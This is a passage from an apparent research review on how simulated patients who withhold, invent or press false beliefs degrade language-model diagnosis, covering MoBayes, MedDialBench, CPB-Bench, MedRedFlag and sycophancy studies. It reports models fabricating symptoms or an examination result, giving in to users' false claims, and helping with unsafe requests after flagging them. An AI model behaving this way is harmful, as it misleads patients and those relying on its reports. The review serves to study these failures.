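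If *f* is 0.02, the ceiling is 50, so odds of 1 to 99 become at most 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. Further questions cannot raise it, but one independent test with a likelihood ratio of 19 turns the odds into 950 to 99, or about 91%. The limit on questioning is consistent with experiments on simulated patients, in which questioning did not make up for invented symptoms.

Reports can become less convincing as more of them agree. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police identity parades in which every witness picks out the same suspect. They assumed that 1% of parades are so badly run that nine witnesses in ten would choose the suspect whether or not he was guilty. If the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and it begins to fall after the third.

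The same thing can happen with symptoms. The next table again uses a prior of 1%. Its last column assumes that 2% of people, ill or not, report every symptom, and that everyone else answers with the error rates used earlier.

| Answers that fit the disease, with none against | Probability if all answers are independent | Probability if 2% of people recite the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
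| 3 | 41% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | 11% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3% |

The probability falls after three answers because few people with the disease have all ten symptoms and remember to report them. So as matching answers accumulate, they are more likely to come from someone reciting the symptoms. If everyone with the disease reported all ten, the ratio would rise to 50 and stay there.

Gunn and colleagues conclude that a rule for acting above some probability also needs an upper limit, to catch suspiciously uniform evidence. In medicine, such evidence is a good reason to order a test but a poor reason to turn someone away, since some patients do have every symptom in the textbook.

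The test has to be independent of the patient's story. D'Agostini points out that a second analysis is not independent just because another laboratory does it. The principle of measurement must differ too. Likewise, a second doctor who takes the same history hears the same story. Schum and Martin found that people overvalued redundant testimony of this kind when they had to weigh a large body of evidence in their heads, but not when they judged the steps of the reasoning one at a time.

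### What the model leaves out

For most complaints nobody knows *f*, the proportion of patients without the disease who would tell the same story. The highest probability that the story can justify depends heavily on *f*. With a prior of 1%, that probability is about 83% if *f* is 0.002 and about 9% if *f* is 0.1. Studies of exaggeration do not measure *f*, because failing a validity test is different from telling a consistent story about one disease. The proportion also includes people who tell the story truthfully because they have another illness that feels the same, so it varies with the disease and the mix of patients at the clinic.

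The rates *a* and *b* are uncertain too, and the formula assumes, as Johnson states, that they are the same for people with and without the disease. This assumption is doubtful in medicine, because some diseases damage memory and worry may lead healthy people to notice symptoms that mean nothing. If people without the disease invented symptoms twice as often as before (b = 0.2), the ratio in the first example would drop from 4.1 to 2.7 and the probability from 18% to 13%.

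Tests also err, and repeating a test does not help if the cause of the error persists. If a nurse puts the wrong name on a blood sample, the result will be wrong however often the laboratory repeats the analysis. Gunn and colleagues give a similar example from computing. A program that repeatedly tests whether a number is prime cannot reduce its error rate below the chance that a memory fault has corrupted the program.

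### Keeping the arithmetic outside the language model

When a language model suggests a diagnosis, nobody can look up what likelihood ratio it gave to a symptom or what prior it started from. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves the probability calculation into a separate program. The language model never sees the probabilities. It only turns the patient's replies into entries such as "fever: yes" and puts the next question into ordinary words. The separate program holds a table of how common each of 314 findings is in each of 49 diseases. After each reply, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. When one disease passes a set probability, the program names it. If none does within a fixed number of questions, it gives no diagnosis.

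Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on simulated patients. On 100 cases from DDxPlus, a large collection of synthetic patient records, MoBayes with the small model GPT-5.4-nano ranked the right disease first 82% of the time. The best rival method, which instructed the same model to reason by Bayes' rule in its own words, did so 60% of the time. On 100 cases based on US medical licensing questions, however, MoBayes reached 70% and a rival system of several cooperating AI agents reached 80%.

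The DDxPlus test favoured MoBayes, because MoBayes's table came from about a million records in the same collection as the test cases. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which the larger model GPT-5.4 wrote the table for 18 diseases. Over 50 cases, GPT-5.4-nano was right in 52% alone and 70% inside MoBayes, while GPT-5.4 alone was right in 72%. Doing the arithmetic outside the model therefore brought a weak model nearly level with a much more expensive one. When the patients came from a table written by another company's model, MoBayes's accuracy fell to 52%.

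The researchers also made the simulated patients overanxious, distrustful, confused or long-winded. MoBayes still gave a diagnosis in at least 96% of cases. A language model working alone gave one to only 40% of the overanxious patients and 36% of the distrustful ones, and Kesmen and colleagues describe its performance as collapsing. But the diagnoses it did give these patients were correct in 80% and 89% of cases, almost exactly as often as those from MoBayes. Withholding a diagnosis may be the right response to a patient who is hiding something. MoBayes did well while diagnosing nearly every patient partly because the simulated patients had instructions to answer truthfully about the findings in their files.

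MoBayes makes no allowance for untrue answers. It gives hesitant answers less weight, but the weight reflects the program's estimate of how likely it is to have interpreted the reply correctly, so a plain "yes" counts in full even if it is wrong. In the first example of this section, a plain "yes" would raise the probability from 5% to 30%, while an honest "I think so" would raise it only to 8%.

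MoBayes also treats the answers as independent, so a consistent story can push a diagnosis arbitrarily close to certainty. In a sample conversation, it gave a collapsed lung a probability of 99.9% after 15 answers, without an examination or an X-ray. If all 49 diseases were equally likely at the start, that figure could be right only if fewer than 1 in 48,000 people without a collapsed lung would give the same answers. Someone with a pulled muscle who has had a collapsed lung before and fears another might well give them.

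False "yes" answers did harm even without planned deception. Across six small language models, MoBayes made 83 wrong diagnoses, and in 41 of them it had recorded more than two symptoms that were not in the patient's file. Some of these false symptoms came from the simulated patient and some from the model that interpreted the replies.

The table and the rule are open to inspection, so a developer could add *a* and *b* to MoBayes to limit how far a patient's word alone can shift the diagnosis. To choose the values, the developer would need to measure misreporting among the patients who will use the system.

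## Experiments with simulated patients who mislead

Researchers seldom know which parts of a real patient's account are false, which makes it hard to measure how much the false parts harm the diagnosis. In experiments with simulated patients, one language model plays a patient from a written case and another plays the doctor. The researchers know the correct diagnosis and can tell the patient model which facts to hide, deny or make up.

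Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in April, reported in *MedDialBench*. Five models each interviewed the same 85 simulated patients 17 times, for a total of 7,225 conversations. The patients behaved differently each time.

### The cases, the patient and the judge

The researchers began with 107 cases from practical medical exams in which students interview actors playing patients. GPT-5.2 broke each case into 8 to 16 facts that a patient could report, such as a symptom, the time it began or a medicine, and left out examination findings and laboratory results. Each of the five doctor models then interviewed every patient once, with the patient cooperating fully. The researchers kept the 85 cases that at least one model solved and dropped the other 22, which they say needed an examination or a scan.

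Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient throughout. Its instructions gave the facts of the case, the behaviour to adopt and a script applying that behaviour to the case, for instance by naming the facts to conceal. A language model wrote the scripts and the researchers reviewed them. The patient stated only the main complaint at first, then gradually began to mislead. In a trial on two cases, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine of the scripted points that the researchers checked, while the three other candidates for the role carried out two, five and six.

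The doctor model had up to 20 turns to ask questions and then had to name a diagnosis. A third model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether this diagnosis meant the same as the correct one. On 220 conversations, its verdicts agreed closely with those of Gemini 3 Pro (kappa = 0.88).

The simulated patients could mislead or obstruct in five ways, each with a mild and a severe grade. The table shows the five models' average accuracy. Its last column counts the models whose accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

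| What the patient does | Grade | Average accuracy | Change in points | Models with a significant fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates and tells the truth | – | 78.8% | – | – |
| Speaks unclearly | Vague | 79.5% | +0.7 | 0 |
| | Incoherent | 81.2% | +2.4 | 0 |
| Misunderstands their health | Partly | 73.0% | −5.9 | 1 |
| | Denies findings completely | 68.5% | −10.3 | 2 |
| Gives an unreliable story | Contradicts themselves at times | 75.8% | −3.1 | 0 |
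| | Invents | 56.5% | −22.4 | 5 |
| Discloses too little | Reluctant | 76.0% | −2.8 | 0 |
| | Withholds | 68.9% | −9.9 | 2 |
| Is difficult to interview | Impatient | 72.2% | −6.6 | 1 |
| | Takes over the conversation | 70.6% | −8.2 | 1 |

The other six set-ups combined two severe behaviours.

### Invented symptoms did the most damage

Simulated patients who invented information reduced accuracy by 19 to 31 points in every model. Those who withheld information reduced it by about 10 points on average, and vague or incoherent speech did not significantly reduce it.

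| Doctor model | Truthful | Incoherent | Withholds | Invents | Withholds and invents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 92.9% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 81.2% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 82.4% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 76.5% | 63.5% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

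Gemini scored highest with truthful patients, but its score fell the most when patients invented things, leaving it behind GPT-5.4. A high score with truthful patients is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does with untruthful ones.

Each model met each patient only once per set-up, so a single case is worth 1.2 points and luck can shift a score by several points. Claude did 7 points better with vague patients than with clear ones, and Qwen did 7 points better with incoherent patients than with clear ones. There may be a small real effect, since incoherent patients talked more and revealed slightly more facts, but much of the gain is probably chance. The smaller losses in the first table are therefore hard to interpret for any one model, but losses of 19 to 31 points in all five models are unlikely to be due to chance.

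Luo and colleagues report that false information ("pollution") did 1.7 to 3.4 times as much damage as missing information ("deficit"). That range compares inventing information with withholding it. Complete denial also introduces false information, but it lowered performance by 10.3 points, almost the same as withholding did. This makes sense because a doctor who hears "no" about a real symptom has much the same picture as one who never hears of it. The experiment therefore shows that inventing information does more damage than leaving it out, but not that all false information does.

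### Why the facts came out and the diagnosis was still wrong

The researchers also measured coverage, the share of a case's facts that the patient revealed during the conversation. With truthful patients, it averaged about 76%. When patients invented symptoms, coverage fell by only 6 percentage points (less than one fact in a 12-fact case), while accuracy fell by 22 points. When patients withheld information, coverage fell by 8 points and accuracy by 10.

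Coverage counts only true facts. A doctor model that is given nine true facts and three invented ones gets the same coverage score as a model given only the nine, but its diagnosis has to account for all twelve. Suppose the true facts favour disease A over disease B by 20 to 1, and the patient then invents a symptom 50 times as common in B as in A. A doctor who believes the patient now favours B by 5 to 2, even though no true fact is missing.

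Withholding information leads to a different kind of mistake. One simulated patient with haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which the blood clots poorly, was bleeding after a tooth extraction but concealed past bruising, swollen joints and a family history of the disorder. The doctor models reasoned soundly from the facts they had and diagnosed ordinary bleeding from the procedure.

### Withholding and inventing together

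Some patients both hide things and make things up, and the combination did more damage than the two separate losses would suggest. Accuracy was 78.8% with truthful patients, 68.9% with withholding ones and 56.5% with inventing ones. Withholding therefore preserved 87% of the correct diagnoses and inventing preserved 72%. If the two acted independently, together they would preserve about 63%, which gives an expected accuracy of 49.4%. The actual figure was 40.2%. Luo and colleagues express this as the ratio of observed to expected accuracy:

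40.2 × 78.8 / (56.5 × 68.9) = 0.81

A ratio of 1 would mean that each behaviour reduces accuracy by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. The ratio of 0.81 means that the models solved about a fifth fewer cases than expected, a shortfall of roughly 8 of the 85 cases. Subtracting both losses from 78.8% instead of multiplying gives 46.5%, which is also well above the observed 40.2%.

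The other pairs that included inventing had ratios of 0.78 (with denial) and 0.70 (with incoherent speech). The three pairs without it had ratios between 0.97 and 1.09. The pairing with incoherent speech is the most surprising, because incoherence alone did no harm, yet adding it to inventing lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%. Current models seem able to extract a true story from a muddled speaker, but they may be much worse at noticing that something does not fit when the story is both muddled and false.

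### Vertigo read as a minor stroke

One of the patients is a 59-year-old man with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, in which loose crystals in the inner ear make the room seem to spin after the head changes position. His attack came on at bedtime, lasted about three minutes and passed completely. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he told the truth, when he only withheld information and when he only followed the inventing script. When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply often called a mini-stroke.

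Under the withholding script, the patient kept back 9 of his 15 facts, including the change of position and the short duration, until the doctor asked directly, explained why the question mattered and reassured him. Under the inventing script, he said that the attack had lasted 10 to 15 minutes and later agreed that it was closer to 3. When both scripts were used together, the longer time went uncorrected. A sudden attack of that length in a man of 59 could well be a mini-stroke.

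*MedDialBench* describes this patient's "fabricating" script in two incompatible ways. In the main text, he makes up slurred speech and blurred vision, both warning signs of a stroke. In the appendix, he invents no symptoms and only contradicts himself about vomiting, the length of the attack and whether he has recovered, and persistent questioning can resolve these contradictions. If the appendix is right, some "fabricating" patients exaggerated and then backed down, so the loss of 22 points may understate the damage done by a patient who invents a symptom and sticks to it.

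Only Qwen 3.5 Plus got the combined case right. It learned the decisive fact by asking whether the attack had begun immediately after a change of head position, such as rolling over in bed. It then cited the result of a Dix-Hallpike manoeuvre, in which a clinician quickly lays the patient back with the head turned to see whether the vertigo returns. The benchmark has no physical examinations, so one of the two language models must have made up the result, but the judge still counted the diagnosis as a success.

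### A drug reaction read as meningitis

Another patient has neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. In the set-up that combined inventing with denial, this patient complained of a pounding headache, a neck that hurt on looking down, and diarrhoea, none of which was in the case. Fever, headache and a painful neck together suggest meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and four of the five models diagnosed it.

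Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines, learned that the patient took haloperidol, an antipsychotic, and made the right diagnosis. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did not ask. The mistake could be serious, because a patient with this syndrome has to stop taking the drug that is causing it.

### Can better questions repair a false account?

Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can recover missing information, but that false information must be checked against sources outside the conversation, such as examination findings, laboratory results or health records. They did not test any such checks, and their benchmark contains no outside information to check against.

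The evidence about questioning comes from comparing models. When patients both withheld information and took over the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which usually asked questions for 17 or 18 turns, lost 9.5 and 11.7 points. Claude and Gemini, which stopped after 9 to 11 turns, lost 14.1 and 16.5. This fits the conclusion, but Qwen asked questions for about 12 turns and lost only 5.9. The five models also differ in many other ways, and the experiments did not test the effect of making the same model ask more questions.

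*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of conversations with simulated patients who hide fears, misconceptions or money worries until the clinician asks about them well. In conversations of about eight turns, 159 human clinicians drew out 56% of the hidden concerns, and five models drew out between 25% and 52%. When conversations could run to 20 turns, two small models drew out more than 93%, but one of them, Qwen-3.5-9B, then listed only 6% of the specific concerns in its written findings. GPT-5.2 stayed at 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 52% to 54%. Extra turns can therefore recover missing information, but only if the model asks about the right things and retains the answers. These patients open up according to a formula that scores each question for qualities such as empathy, so the percentages may not carry over to real people.

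Both cases above complicate the claim that questions cannot help against false information. Qwen asked about head position and Claude asked about medicines, and in each case the patient gave a true answer that broke the false story. Questioning can work when the patient has not lied about some decisive fact. If the false story covers that fact too, questioning fails however many questions the doctor asks, because a coherent account can prove only so much. Haloperidol came up only because the patient admitted to taking it. A pharmacy record would have shown the prescription even if the patient had denied taking it.

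### Weaknesses in the design

When MedDialBench tests invented information, every simulated patient invents some, so the 22-point drop is the average loss of accuracy for patients who mislead in this way, not a forecast for a clinic. If 1 patient in 20 behaved like this, average accuracy would fall by about one point, but the average would hide the fact that nearly all the harm fell on that one patient.

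The simulated patients' behaviour is also fixed, whereas a real patient might withdraw a claim when the doctor explains why it matters, or grow more stubborn under questioning. Luo and colleagues fixed the behaviour so that every model would face the same kind of patient, which makes the comparison fairer but the conversations less lifelike.

Using a model as judge is a smaller problem, since deciding whether two names mean the same disease is fairly easy. Qwen3-Max also judged harder questions. It judged that the patient model followed its instructions in 94% of 70 conversations with misleading or difficult patients. It also attributed the error to false statements in 22% to 32% of cases in which patients gave false information, but this figure is rough because its agreement with the second judge on this question was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47).

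Dropping the 22 unsolved cases raised all the scores. If they had been kept and counted as failures, Gemini would have diagnosed about 72% of truthful patients correctly instead of 91%. The selection may also exaggerate the losses slightly. A model could have solved a hard case by luck when the patient was truthful, which would keep the case in the benchmark, and then failed it later for reasons unrelated to the patient's behaviour. This could explain a few percentage points, but not the gap between inventing and the other behaviours, because all of them were tested on the same 85 cases.

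The benchmark includes no examinations or tests, so it models a chatbot used alone at home fairly well but a clinic poorly. A clinician who suspected meningitis would examine the neck and order tests before settling on that diagnosis. The scoring also treats all wrong diagnoses alike, although mistaking harmless vertigo for a mini-stroke is much safer than the reverse.

### Do simulated patients mislead as people do?

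Claude Opus 4.5 played every patient, and another model might have played them differently. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested this on only 100 cases. With GPT-4o as the doctor, accuracy was 30%, 31% and 29% when three different models played the patient. But those patients were told to stick to the record, and lying consistently is harder. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.1 followed only two of the nine scripted points and behaved like a mildly reserved but cooperative patient. If GPT-5.1 had played the patients, the doctor models would probably have looked much more robust than they are.

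Simulated patients can also invent symptoms without being told to. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) found that an unconstrained patient model made up symptoms in 24% of its responses. Instructions to stay truthful reduced this to 18%, and a separate program that compared each statement with the patient's record reduced it to 7%. A benchmark without such a safeguard may therefore give its doctor models false information even when its patients are meant to be truthful. The patient in that test was Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, and newer ones do better. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), replies from a patient played by Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the record about 98% to 99.5% of the time.

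*The Average Patient* (2026) gives some direct evidence on whether models pretend the way people do. It compared 17 models playing patients with real people who had filled in the same questionnaires about depression, anxiety, trauma and other problems. At any given total score, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people's, wherever there was enough data to measure this. Real people with a high depression score answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, because even severely depressed people lack some symptoms. The models did so for at most 4.5%.

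One part of the study tested deliberate faking. In an earlier experiment, researchers had asked 39 uninjured students to feign an injury to get a tuition deduction, and had compared them with 69 injured students. The feigning students did not report higher totals than the injured students, and they answered "not at all" nearly as often. When the models received the same instructions, 15 of the 17 reported higher totals and a larger share of "extremely" answers than when they played genuine patients. The students who faked were therefore more restrained than the models and harder to distinguish from genuine patients.

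The evidence concerns questionnaires on trauma symptoms and a small group of students, so it doesn't transfer directly to a man describing vertigo. If the pattern holds in conversation, simulated liars tell fuller and more textbook-like stories than real ones. It is unclear whether this would make MedDialBench too hard or too easy. A textbook story of meningitis makes that diagnosis much more likely, but it also gives a wary doctor more to be suspicious of.

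Outside medicine, researchers have compared simulated users with people on the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information up front, and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users overestimated how often an AI agent would succeed with real people on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. A simulated patient told to cooperate is therefore probably easier to interview than an ordinary person, which would make the baseline measured with truthful patients too high.

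### Other benchmarks: where they agree

In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) created MAQuE, a benchmark with 3,000 simulated patients. They made the patients more difficult one step at a time to see how patient behaviour affects the result, using the small model GPT-4o-mini as the doctor.

| Patient's behaviour, each step added to the last | Diagnostic accuracy | Share of facts obtained |
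| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers plainly | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Reveals at most three facts per turn | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Speaks vaguely or colloquially | 52.0% | 39.7% |
| Misremembers, misunderstands or gets upset | 51.4% | 39.5% |

Accuracy fell as patients became less helpful in both MAQuE and MedDialBench, but vague language did the most harm in MAQuE and none in MedDialBench. The fixed order of the steps makes it hard to say how much each would lower accuracy alone. A plausible explanation for the difference is that vague patients in MAQuE revealed fewer facts in conversations limited to 10 rounds, while incoherent patients in MedDialBench talked at length, revealed slightly more than usual, and spoke with much stronger doctor models. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that speech that is both unclear and brief might do harm.

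VeriSim's findings agree with MAQuE's. Its simulated patients forget dates, use the wrong words, ramble, panic or conceal embarrassing habits, and its checking program blocks most invented symptoms. With these patients, seven openly available models lost 15 to 25 percentage points of accuracy and needed 34% to 55% more turns. Mistral-7B dropped from 58% to 34%, and the best of the seven, Qwen-2.5-72B, from 85% to 69%. Mansouri and colleagues attributed 44% of the failures to tangential remarks that misled the model. For example, a pneumonia patient who rambles about a family trip may get a diagnosis of a travel-related infection. So accounts that contain little invention can still greatly reduce accuracy, at least in older and smaller models. Each patient had two of these problems at once, and some of the problems involved withholding information, so the loss can't be attributed to unclear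 speech alone.

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the doubts about simulation. Its benchmark, CPB-Bench, contains 692 dialogues from real or role-played consultations, 595 in Chinese and 97 in English, in which the patient contradicts themselves, states a medical falsehood, proposes their own diagnosis or resists care. The researchers cut each dialogue off at that point and asked 11 models for the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, such as accepting a false claim without correcting it, and people reviewed the flagged replies.

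Failures were rare. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, failed 68 times in 692 dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 10 times and GPT-5 only twice. For this count, nobody reviewed the replies that GPT-4o had passed, so the true numbers may be higher. Contradictions caused 100 of the 189 failures, although only 13% of the dialogues contained them. In one, a parent said at the same time that the baby had started on a little millet porridge and that the baby had had no new foods. Models tended to pick one of the conflicting statements and continue the dialogue.

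The low failure rates on CPB-Bench do not contradict MedDialBench. In CPB-Bench, patients contradict themselves or make medically absurd claims, which a model can spot in the text using general knowledge. A model cannot tell an invented headache from a real one in this way. The mild grade in MedDialBench, in which patients sometimes contradict themselves, lowered scores by only 3 points on average, which is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues for strong models.

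When Li and colleagues planted more dangerous errors in real dialogues, failures became much more common. One set of 50 contained abnormal measurements. For example, a patient says their diabetes is under control with a blood sugar of 800, several times the normal level. GPT-4 failed to challenge 31 of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2. When the models failed, they usually reassured the patient or changed the subject. In another set, a parent first described a baby as ill and then as well, or the reverse. GPT-5 left the contradiction unresolved 15 times when the baby became "well" and 9 times when the baby became "ill". The change from ill to well is more dangerous because the model may disregard a real symptom.

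Both CPB-Bench and MAQuE show that changing the instructions is an unreliable remedy. In MAQuE, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 51.4% to 48.0%, and giving it a checklist of what a human doctor would ask about lowered it to 48.6%. In CPB-Bench, step-by-step reasoning raised the same model's failures from 16 to 40. Warning the model in advance about the four kinds of failure cut GPT-4's failures from 30 to 1, but it also made GPT-4 issue needless corrections in 45 of 352 ordinary dialogues, up from 3. GPT-4o alone judged these comparisons, and it matched human reviewers only 78% of the time. Needless corrections at that rate would annoy patients and might teach them to ignore the chatbot's warnings.

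When Li and colleagues let a simulated patient continue each of the 189 failed conversations, the doctor model corrected its mistake in only 4 of them.

### Newer models

The companies whose models *MedDialBench* tested have since released stronger ones, but there seems to be no published rerun with them. Many newer benchmarks deliberately keep false information out of the patient's answers. *TeleMedBench*, which includes GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as doctors, treats fidelity to the record as a mark of a good simulated patient. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, lets patients minimise or withhold symptoms but forbids them to contradict the facts. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the simulated patient whenever it departs from its record. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model takes a history, but a high score is no evidence of how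 the model handles patients who invent things.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) is an exception. It uses a simulated patient who keeps repeating a mistaken belief about the diagnosis. In its illustrative case, a nonexistent disease replaced the correct diagnosis as a model's first choice within one turn.

Newer models generally diagnose well. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which scores whole consultations, Claude Opus 5 named the right disease in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, but they met every criterion for a good consultation in only 29.4% and 24.3% of cases, respectively. GPT-6 Astra missed 12% of the questions that the benchmark marks as essential. In the drug-reaction case, two models failed to ask about medicines.

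## Written tests with false premises and pressure

A patient can describe his symptoms accurately and still mislead a chatbot if he has settled on the wrong diagnosis, believes something untrue about a treatment or insists on a drug he does not need. A model could catch many of these mistakes from medical knowledge alone. To test whether models do, researchers mostly use written questions and scripted exchanges, where they know the right answer and can change one sentence at a time.

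### What models get wrong when the input is accurate

Models make some errors regardless of what the patient believes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 cases based on questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated every plausible step in each case, such as a test, drug or referral, from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). An answer makes an error of omission if it leaves out a step that scored 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one that scored 3 or less. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

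The July 2026 version compares 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools made the fewest. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The scoring was strict and often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. However, a patient is unlikely to notice a real omission, because an incomplete answer looks much like a complete one.

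Doctors did not always make good use of the models either. Wu and colleagues gave six cases to each of 101 US generalist physicians. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out good advice from the model and still scored below many of the models working alone.

The NOHARM cases contain the details that a doctor would think to include. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) used 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama. They also marked answers down for failing to ask an essential question. The models dated from late 2024, and the questions contained no deliberate errors.

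### Correcting a false belief and answering anyway

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected real questions in which the patient assumes something false or unsafe. They used GPT-5 to search 33,090 exchanges on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions, looking for those in which the clinician had in effect answered a different question from the one asked. After filtering, 1,103 exchanges remained, about 3%.

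In one example, modelled on a real post, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red. She thinks there is a splinter in it and asks how to remove it. Foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes, so the right answer is to tell her to have it examined at once. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to remove it.

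The researchers asked five models 100 of the questions and scored each answer on whether it corrected at least one false assumption and on whether it gave the patient what she had asked for anyway.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered as asked anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

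The two GPT-5 figures add up to 161 out of 100, so at least 61 of its answers did both. In a physician review of ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, the correction took up 5% of the text or less in three.

The scoring is strict. Any answer that describes how to remove the splinter counts as answering as asked, even if it also advises going to an emergency department, and a woman who went there as advised would come to no harm. GPT-5 judged the answers, including its own, although physicians agreed with its verdicts 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results as judge.

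Warnings in the prompt had a limited effect. When Sambara and colleagues told the models to identify any false assumptions before answering, the share of answers that went along with the question fell from 80% to 56% for Qwen, but only from 60% to 55% for Claude and from 73% to 72% for GPT-5. They then gave the models a list of the false assumptions, taken from the clinician's reply. Claude still answered as asked in 33% of cases and GPT-5 in 60%. So the stronger models' main difficulty was that they answered as asked even after spotting the mistake, not that they missed it.

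### Wording and pushback

The wording of a question can convey a belief that the patient never states. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. One question in each pair was worded positively and the other negatively. For instance, one might ask whether a treatment was safe and the other whether it was dangerous. The model received the same clinical trial summaries for both questions, and another model judged whether the two answers reached the same overall conclusion.

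Answers to a hopeful question and its negative counterpart agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same hopeful question twice. Changing the wording lowered agreement by about four points, while nearly a quarter of the answers disagreed even when the wording stayed the same, though some of this may be the judge's error. The gap grew to nearly eight points in four-turn conversations that ended with the patient thanking the model for its supposed recommendation. The researchers never asked a negative question twice, so they can't rule out that odd phrasings such as "How ineffective is X for Y?" produced less stable answers for reasons unrelated to the patient's expectations.

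A patient can also dispute an answer after getting it. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it shifts towards the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, took 500 medical questions from US National Institutes of Health websites and wrote one plausible false claim for each, which a physician checked. The claim appeared either in the user's opening question or in a reply after the model had answered correctly. The researchers also varied the user's stated occupation, any invented sources, and whether the model's instructions contained the correct answer. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 1.2 million trials.

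| Condition | Adopted the claim when it came first | Adopted it after answering correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trials | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| User cites no source | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| User cites one invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| User cites several invented sources | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| User is a layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| User says they are a physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| Instructions omit the correct answer | 3.7% | 7.8% |
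| Instructions contain the correct answer | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The last row matters most for verification. Even after being given the correct answer, the models abandoned it in about one in sixteen replies when the user objected. Access to a reliable source therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot will stick to it.

Invented sources made the models more likely to adopt a false claim when it came first and less likely when it came as an objection. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered can use its reasoning to check the citation, whereas a model that receives the question, claim and citation together may treat the citation as support. However, the two columns measure slightly different events, because the second includes only trials in which the model began with a correct answer. An earlier test on the same question bank found the opposite, with more sycophancy when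 the claim came first.

The average was 7%, but rates ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge, so it marked its own answers, but its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.87). The topic mattered even more than the model. The models adopted false claims in 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk, compared with 5.5% of trials about symptoms and diagnosis.

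### Demanding a treatment

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated three emergency patients whose symptoms are genuine but do not justify what they ask for. A 40-year-old with three days of back pain wants opioids, a 35-year-old with a blocked nose and facial pain wants antibiotics, and a 30-year-old with a migraine-like headache wants a CT scan. Gemini 2.5 Flash played all three, with instructions never to accept a refusal. It kept pressing for ten exchanges, using fear, stories about friends, persistence, supposed research, or acting as if the matter were already decided. The doctor models had the relevant guideline in their instructions.

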